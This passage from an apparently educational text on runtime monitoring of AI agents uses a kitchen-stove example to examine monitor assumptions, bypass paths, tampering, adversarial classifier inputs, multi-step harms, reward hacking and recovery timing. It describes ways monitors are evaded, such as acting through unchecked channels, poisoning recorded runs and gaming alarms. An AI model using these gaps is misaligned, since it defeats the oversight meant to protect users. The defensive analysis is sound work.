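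The two probabilities also depend partly on judgement, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If the complex system fails in testing, for instance, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. The assessor can avoid assuming that the doubts are independent by using the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same limit for $p_B$, can be 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, covers the same problem for a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had experience in assigning probabilities of imperfection, so their example values are only illustrations.

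### Monitors watching monitors

A second monitor that receives only the first one's trace and verdict can catch mistakes in the first one's code, but it can't check any assumptions about the kitchen that the first one couldn't. The verdict was computed from the trace, so the second monitor has no new information about the kitchen. The two kitchens with the stuck sensor still look identical, and adding more monitors of this kind wouldn't change that.

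An added monitor helps with the other assumptions when it makes an independent observation. A thermometer above the hob would read differently in the two kitchens. If it shows 200 degrees while the stove sensor shows "off", at least one reading is wrong, and the monitor can raise an alarm without knowing which. A timer can detect a crash of the first monitor by checking that it sends a signal every second. Without this regular signal, a crashed monitor would be indistinguishable from one with nothing to report, since neither would send anything.

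The agent can also get a new observation by acting. Before cooking, it could light the burner for a moment and check that *stove_on* changes. This would expose a sensor already stuck at "off", but not one that sticks later.

Each added monitor still leaves some pair of worlds that the monitors can't tell apart. For example, the thermometer and the stove sensor might fail together because they share a power supply. People stop adding monitors when they decide that the remaining combinations of failures are unlikely enough. That decision requires evidence from outside the monitors, such as tests in which a technician disconnects the power.

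### Tracking assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Zizyte and colleagues, the 2020 edition of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires run-time monitoring of whether the system responds correctly to faults and whether the assumptions of the safety case remain valid. It also requires fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce faults such as bad sensor readings.

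*Runtime Certification* goes further and proposes doing part of certification while the system runs. Developers would state goals, evidence and arguments explicitly, and runtime verification would supply some of the evidence. This suits systems whose final configuration is not known in advance, such as an agent that receives a new language model after installation.

For the stove monitor, a record of assumptions could look like this:

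| Assumption in the safety case | Check in operation | Action if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The stove sensor works | Brief test before cooking, comparison with the thermometer | Stop unattended cooking and repair the sensor |
| "Unsafe" cannot directly follow "on, in kitchen" | Count forbidden transitions | Inspect the action log before changing the rule |
| Long errands are no more common than in the recordings | Track how long errands take | Record new runs and recalculate the risk |
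| The agent uses the model that produced the recordings | Compare version numbers | Suspend the risk estimates until new tests |
| The stove rule covers every serious harm | No automatic check | Review after every near miss and at fixed intervals |

Such a record requires somebody to write the assumptions down. Zizyte and colleagues belong to a testing programme that examined more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years, most of which had no testable safety specification in their design documents. Only one mature commercial or defence system in their analysis had such a specification, and testers found 22 of its 27 bugs only because they checked safety rules as well as looking for crashes.

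Somebody must also act on the results. In another of the systems, a robot that assists people, the testers found that an arm could hit the robot's own body. They reported the fault, but the developers did not fix it. The collision later happened in use and damaged the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair.

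## Which threats does such a monitor not address?

A monitor can apply a correct rule to correct readings and still fail to prevent harm. The agent may act through a channel that the monitor doesn't read, an attacker may choose data that a predicate misclassifies, or the alarm may come too late. Security researchers faced some of these problems in the early 1970s, when they asked what properties a program needs before people can rely on it to control access to a shared computer.

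### Three requirements from 1972

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that advised the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Existing defences kept outsiders away from it, but did little against a user with a legitimate account who wrote hostile programs. The panel recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

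- It must always run. If some programs can skip the check, people have to trust those programs as much as the monitor itself.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check is worthless if a hostile program can change it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it always runs and gives the right answer.

A Honeywell system of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was off while the operating system carried out tasks for the program, such as input and output. An engineer could count the operating system as part of the monitor, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson warned that a failed break-in attempt would still have left the system's security unknown.

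The requirements cover only some of the ways in which a threat can escape a monitor:

| Why the threat escapes | Example in the kitchen | Requirement that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The action doesn't pass through the monitor | The agent lights the stove through an app that the monitor doesn't check | Always runs |
| Someone alters the monitor or its policy | An update changes T from ten minutes to a hundred | Tamper-proof |
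| An attacker shapes what the predicates read | A visitor's message misleads the classifier that looks for private data | None |
| The property omits the harm | The agent washes dishes while the pot boils dry | None |
| The response fails | The agent gets the warning but doesn't go back | None |

Anderson also left out user identification, physical security, communications and faulty hardware, which other measures had to cover. The stuck stove sensor is an example of faulty hardware.

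### Actions outside the monitor's reach

Many monitors for language-model agents sit between the agent and its tools and check each call. *Kairos* (2026) points out that these monitors receive only the actions the agent declares. If the agent runs a script, the monitor receives one call, whatever the script then does to files and the network. *Kairos* instead places the monitor on the host computer, where all data enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment.

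A call can also do more than its description suggests, for example after an update to a tool. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) writes Req(a) for the effects that the monitor has verified for an action a, and Eff(S, a) for those that the action really has in state S. The monitor's approval is reliable only if

$$\mathrm{Eff}(S, a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a).$$

Suppose an update lets the kitchen timer preheat the oven. The monitor approves a request to set the timer, and the oven comes on as well.

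Some recent monitors come with proofs that hold however badly the agent behaves. The proof in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) applies even if an attacker controls the agent's instructions or the agent breaks the rules on purpose. But it covers only network, file and program-execution effects, and only if the monitor intercepts each one before it happens. It doesn't cover physical effects, such as a robot arm knocking over a pan. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that checking is complete only if the agent has no way to act without being checked, because an unchecked action can make the world unsafe even when every checked action follows the rules.

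Engineers can't tell from a monitor's code whether the system has execution paths that bypass it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) therefore assumes that each deployment has no such paths and that the checking program is protected. Somebody has to inspect the installed system to verify these assumptions.

A monitor that reads the state of the world is less likely to miss the effects of actions that bypass it than one that reads only the agent's calls. The predicate *stove_on* becomes true whether the agent, a toddler or another app lights the burner. The monitor can't block an action that never reached it, but it can raise an alarm about the result.

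### A test environment that wasn't isolated

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case in which an assumption about isolation was false. The company tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into machines on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the tests assumed no internet access and the instructions told the models they had none. The models gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that supplied the test environment knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs that month.

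A monitor could have inherited the same false assumption. Suppose its rule is "act only on machines in the simulation", and its predicate counts every machine the model can reach as part of the simulation. The predicate is correct while the network is isolated, but once the network has a live connection, it also counts a real company's server as part of the simulation, so the monitor raises no alarm. Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

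### Changes to the monitor's rules or data

A predictive monitor's formula, alarm threshold and recorded runs all affect its verdict, so they need protection from tampering as well as its code. Suppose 2 of 20 recorded errands were unsafe, so the estimated chance of staying safe is 90% and the monitor warns at θ = 0.95. If somebody adds 80 invented safe errands, the estimate rises to 98% and the warnings stop, although the code is unchanged. The agent should therefore have no permission to edit the recorded runs, and engineers should keep a record of where each one came from.

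A safety rule in a language model's prompt gives even less protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted data the rule should control, so the data can override the rule however carefully it is worded. The monitor therefore has to be outside the model. Even an outside monitor is not enough if it is itself a language model, because it reads text that the agent controls.

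A language model also fails Anderson's size requirement. If 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely, a network with billions of parameters is certainly too large. The same objection applies to a small rule engine that gets its predicates from a trained classifier, because people can check the rules line by line but can only sample the classifier's errors.

### Why a measured error rate may not hold against an attacker

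Solko-Breslin and colleagues, whose monitor combines classifier scores into an upper limit on risk, assume that an attacker may influence the agent's instructions and data, and may even be its user. The attacker may also know the available tools, the policy and how often each tool fails. But they assume the attacker can't bypass or disable the monitor or change the policy, which restates two of Anderson's requirements. They also assume the attacker can't influence how often the classifiers and tools fail.

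This last condition is hard to guarantee because an error rate is an average over ordinary inputs. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use, and let m(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. If C is the set of inputs that an attacker can produce, then

$$\text{ordinary error rate} = \sum_x P(x)\,m(x), \qquad \text{worst rate on chosen inputs} = \max_{x \in C} m(x).$$

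Suppose a redaction tool fails only on account numbers in one rare format, which appears in 1% of files. Its ordinary error rate is 1%, but it fails every time for somebody who always uses that format. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't help, because it allows for an unlucky sample of ordinary files, not for somebody deliberately choosing difficult ones. An attacker who doesn't know the weakness can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

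The error carries over into the monitor's risk calculation. In the earlier example of a redacted file A merged with file B, the worst-case risk was 0.3. If an attacker has written A so that redaction always fails, the worst case is 1, but the monitor still reports 0.3, which is correct for the numbers it received.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues give two possible grounds for their assumption and leave further validation outside the scope of their paper. The first is that failures come only from causes an attacker can't influence, for instance because the classifier receives only trusted data. This is hard to reconcile with their press-release example, in which the classifier rates messages from the user, who may be the attacker. The second is that engineers have trained the classifier to withstand the specific changes an attacker can make. This requires them to know which changes are possible,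 and resistance to one kind doesn't establish resistance to another.

The measured rate is still useful for accidents, such as an employee forgetting that a file contains salaries. A cautious designer could treat content from an untrusted source as sensitive even when the classifier labels it non-sensitive. This would block more legitimate work, but the protection wouldn't depend on how an attacker words the content.

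### Harm from a combination of permitted steps

Each step of a task can be harmless when the whole task is not. *SEAM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines such cases formally. For an instruction I and the screens $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ that the agent reads,

$$\mathrm{harm}(I) = \text{false}, \qquad \mathrm{harm}(o_i) = \text{false for every } i, \qquad \mathrm{harm}(I, o_1, \ldots, o_n) = \text{true}.$$

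Each test spreads three facts over different pages: one about a person, one about an object, and one that connects them. For example, a calendar might show that a dinner guest is allergic to peanuts, a shop page might list peanuts as an ingredient in a sauce, and a menu might include that sauce in the guest's meal. A monitor that checks one page at a time would find nothing wrong.

Every SEAM task also has a harmless version in which one fact about the object is different, such as the sauce containing no peanuts. An agent or monitor that refuses everything would therefore fail half the tests.

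A monitor has to store the relevant facts to detect such a combination. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do this for confidential data by recording how sensitive each file is and carrying that information along when the agent copies or merges files. But the monitor records only what whoever wrote the policy thought to track, so a monitor that tracks only confidentiality will have no record of the peanuts.

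*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a monitor that compares the consequences of an agent's actions with the user's restrictions for the task. Without the monitor, two agents caused unauthorised effects in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. In an audit of 120 violations, the monitor raised alerts for 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. Without the comparison with the user's restrictions, the monitor gave only generic warnings about sensitive actions. It then detected only 37.5% of violations, and false alerts rose to 12.5%.

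Adding a human reviewer doesn't recover the missed violations, because the reviewer is asked only about those the monitor reports. Reviewers in the same work also had trouble with harms that depended on several steps, approving seven of 30 such violations with each of the two interfaces tested.

The steps may be spread over several agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that gives each of its assistants one part of a harmful task. No assistant's trace contains the harm, but the combined traces do. The coordinator's trace is the natural one to monitor because it contains every request, but the organisation doing the monitoring must be able to read it. If somebody else runs the coordinator, a company that runs one of the assistants has only that assistant's trace.

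A monitor also can't detect harms that show up only in data it doesn't read. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested two monitors on scripted sequences of tool actions, with no live agent. One checked the timing of approvals, and the other checked the destination and text of each report. When a report contained a secret key, the timing monitor couldn't detect it because it didn't receive the text. The other monitor rejected the report, but it searched the text for only one particular string, so it would not detect a different secret.

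Sometimes data about an action, however complete, can't show whether the action is legitimate. The same email may be legitimate if the owner asked for it and an attack if the request came from a planted document. *Kairos* argues that a monitor can only approximate where a request came from, and that nobody can fully specify the owner's intentions in advance. A monitor that must either allow or block each action will therefore block some legitimate work or allow some attacks.

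### Training a system against its monitor

Developers might use a monitor's alarms as a training signal, so that the agent loses points whenever it breaks the stove rule. The agent can avoid every alarm by stepping into the kitchen for one second every nine minutes. An agent trained without this penalty might never do this. But an agent tries many behaviours during training, which strengthens the ones that score well, so it may learn to make one-second visits if they leave more time for other tasks.

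Researchers call this reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from an environment with missing constraints, but notes that the boundary is unclear. The one-second visits exploit a flaw in the reward. If a simulated agent instead learned to stop the kitchen clock through a software bug, the reward could be reasonable, and the simulator would need fixing.

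Training can therefore make a predicate less accurate without changing the predicate. Suppose "no alarm" means "no danger" in 99% of an agent's runs before training. Training makes high-scoring runs more common, including any among the other 1%. The effect resembles that of an attacker choosing difficult inputs, but it requires no attacker or intention to deceive.

Training can make a model harder to monitor even when the monitor plays no part in it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained language models on faulty rewards in three tasks. A second language model then read their written reasoning to identify the runs in which they exploited the fault. On average, it flagged only 18% of those runs. The paper also cites several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which training against a monitor made models harder to monitor.

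*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports earlier findings that training with a monitor's penalties can produce either honest behaviour or behaviour that hides the problem from the monitor. The number of alarms could fall in either case, so developers need another measure to tell them apart.

For the kitchen, that measure could be the temperature of the pot or a person's judgement of a sample of runs, as long as neither affects the agent's reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends recording real task results separately from the reward. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the pot temperature looks good, they are selecting agents by that measure too, and it becomes less independent of the training.

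Keeping the monitor out of training doesn't fully remove the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that exploit flaws in their instructions after deployment. Five of its eight test settings don't involve coding, the source of much of the earlier evidence.

### Acting while recovery is still possible

In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the system until a monitor hands control to a simpler backup. The backup can help only from certain states. Call this recoverable set R:

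$$R = \{\,s : \text{the backup controller, starting from } s, \text{ never reaches an unsafe state}\,\}.$$

A state can be safe at the moment and still lie outside R, as when a car is one metre from a wall at full speed. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup before the system leaves R. It also has to allow for its own delay, so every state that the learned controller could reach before the backup takes over must be in R.

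Suppose an aircraft on a taxiway is drifting to one side and will cross the edge in 30 metres. The backup applies the brakes, which slow the plane by 2 metres per second every second, and it takes one second to start. With speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, the plane needs a distance of

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 10 metres per second this is 35 metres, so the plane will leave the taxiway even if the alarm sounds immediately. At 5 metres per second it is about 11 metres, and an immediate alarm is early enough to keep the plane on the taxiway.

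The delay includes sensing, computing, switching and the response of the brakes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that the average delay isn't a sufficient guide. If the delay is usually one second but occasionally three, the faster plane occasionally needs 55 metres. The survey also recommends keeping enough power in reserve for braking, and running urgent protection on the machine itself so it doesn't depend on a network. A person with an emergency button is rarely an adequate substitute, because people react too slowly to prevent many collisions and may lack the information or training to decide when to press it.

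### The aircraft-taxiing demonstration

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a test of this approach by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment company. A neural network used camera images to estimate where the centre line was and guide the steering. Three conventional monitors estimated the plane's distance from the line:

- One added up velocity readings from GPS.
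- One used conventional image processing to find the painted line.
- One added up acceleration readings, for use when the other two weren't available.

A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest estimated confidence. Another program then told the plane to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt, based on its current position and where it would stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary halts on the runway. Engineers generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

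To provoke errors, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the plane safe in both cases. These examples show that the design can work, but Cofer doesn't report how often it failed or stopped the plane needlessly.

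The three monitors also depend on one another. The image-processing monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the acceleration monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the image processing mistakes another painted line for the centre line, all three can be wrong in the same direction.

Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. This seems plausible on a taxiway, because the safety rule is about position and the backup only has to slow down or stop. The team's next problem was collision avoidance in flight, where a plane can't halt. Its backup had to choose a manoeuvre, and the safety goal depended on assumptions about how other aircraft would behave. If the backup needs its own neural network, engineers have a second component that they can't fully verify. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex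 Systems with AI Components*, which applies runtime monitoring to a similar centre-line system, notes that verifying such networks often gives only weak guarantees.

### Warning an agent or taking control

A household agent driven by a language model may have no backup controller, so its monitor may only be able to warn the model. With ProbGuard's warnings, about 14% of Wang and Wei's household runs were still unsafe. A warning works only if the model responds by choosing a suitable action and completes it in time.

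Control isn't automatically better, because it has to act on the hazard. Suppose the agent is two minutes' walk from the kitchen with the stove on, and T is ten minutes:

| Response | Latest time it can work | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | Before minute eight | The agent heeds the warning and walks straight back |
| Halt the agent | Never | Nothing can, since the stove stays on and the agent stays away |
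| Shut off the gas, which takes five seconds | Just before 9:55 | The valve, its power supply and its connection work |

Halting the agent guarantees the violation that the monitor was supposed to prevent. The gas valve is a better backup because it doesn't need the agent's cooperation and makes almost every state with a lit burner recoverable. But the valve needs its own safety analysis, for example to check that gas can't escape unlit when somebody reopens it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* argues more generally that designers must specify the actions allowed in a safe mode separately from the rule that allows or blocks individual actions.

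Some digital actions have no equivalent of the valve. For example, no controller can take back a confidential file once the agent has sent it to a stranger. *Kairos* therefore holds an action's effects until the monitor has checked them. If the agent edits a document, for example, the change first appears only in a copy that the agent can read, and the real document doesn't change until the monitor approves. This gives the monitor more time to decide. If the monitor rejects the change, it must notify the agent, which will otherwise carry on as though the change had gone through.
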